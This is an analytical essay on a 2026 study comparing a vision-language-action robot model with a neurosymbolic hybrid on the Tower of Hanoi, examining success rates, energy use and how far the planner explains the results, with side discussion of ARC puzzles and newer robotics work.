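Robots have to deal with slippery grips and slightly misplaced objects as well as rules. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks on three platforms. They compared a hybrid with π0, an open vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The hybrid divides the job into stages:

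1. An object detector finds the blocks in the camera images.
2. A conventional planning program works out the moves from the starting position, the goal and a set of rules. The rules state what must be true before each action and what the action changes.
3. Small neural networks, trained to imitate demonstrations, steer the arm through each move.

The VLA was trained in two versions. One received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan, one step at a time.

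| | VLA alone | VLA given a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Game with three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Game with four blocks, absent from training | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

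The hybrid outperformed the vision-language-action models (VLAs) on every measure. It was trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, with no games of Hanoi among them, while the VLAs were trained on 300, half of them complete games.

But the planner explains less of the result than it appears to from the headline figures. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the rate in the first row, the VLA alone would finish 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of its games and the hybrid 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, close to the actual 34% and 95%. The difference in how reliably the two systems pick up and place a block is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the gap. Duggan and colleagues also report that the VLA usually failed because it couldn't reach the right position, and seldom because it lost track of the sequence.

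With four blocks, the correct first move is to put the top block on the middle platform, whereas with three blocks it goes on the right. Both VLAs kept making the three-block move. The one with the plan did so even though it received the correct instruction, much like the models that got a correct result from a calculator but reported their own number. The hybrid's planner worked out a new list of moves, and its networks carried them out.

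In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus treats the study as a replication of Apple's findings about language models and the Tower of Hanoi. The four-block result fits that reading, since the VLAs fell back on a memorised routine when the puzzle changed, but the three-block result doesn't, because the main problem there was the robot's grip.

The study also gives little evidence on whether a network could have done the planning. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and goal, it wrote a perfect plan in 84% of 50 attempts, while two small open models never did. Another weakness of the comparison is that they trained π0 with a default setting meant for a different kind of movement data, although turning it off didn't change the overall pattern.

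In Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, says the hybrid is efficient because rules "limit the amount of trial and error during learning". But neither system in this study learned by trial and error, since both imitated demonstrations. A more likely reason is that each of the hybrid's networks had much less to learn. Each network received only the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper and had to learn one short movement.

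### Rules that suit the task

All of this depends on the task having rules that a program can use. Duggan and colleagues' hybrid inferred its rules from the demonstrations, but people had labelled the states that each demonstration linked, and a user has to specify the goal for every game. Blocks suit this approach because a block is either on a platform or not. Marcus likes the result but concedes that the system is "purpose-built", and says he would prefer a general one that could work out what each situation needs.

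The ARC puzzles favour symbolic methods for a similar reason, because each has an exact hidden rule. Case and Danger could write pattern-matchers for counting and movement because Chollet had limited the puzzles to ideas like these. Li and colleagues say their method works best where code can describe the answer. They started from 100 hand-written solutions and later used 160. In their tests, adding more hand-written solutions soon stopped helping, but scores kept rising as they generated more practice puzzles from those solutions. Sutton would expect this, although the method still needed some human knowledge to start with.

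Neural networks are improving at robotics too. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20%, and concludes that the field is "falling to the bitter lesson". Ember-0 is a different test from the block game, so the score doesn't show whether Astra would still gain from a planner.

Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, propose keeping the VLA and giving it rules only for the order of the steps. A graph records which actions depend on which, a memory tracks what the robot has finished, and visual guidance learned from demonstrations shows the network where to look. They are studying this approach on clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. Rules can require the robot to pick up a cup before putting it away, but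 the network still has to determine whether somebody has finished with the cup.
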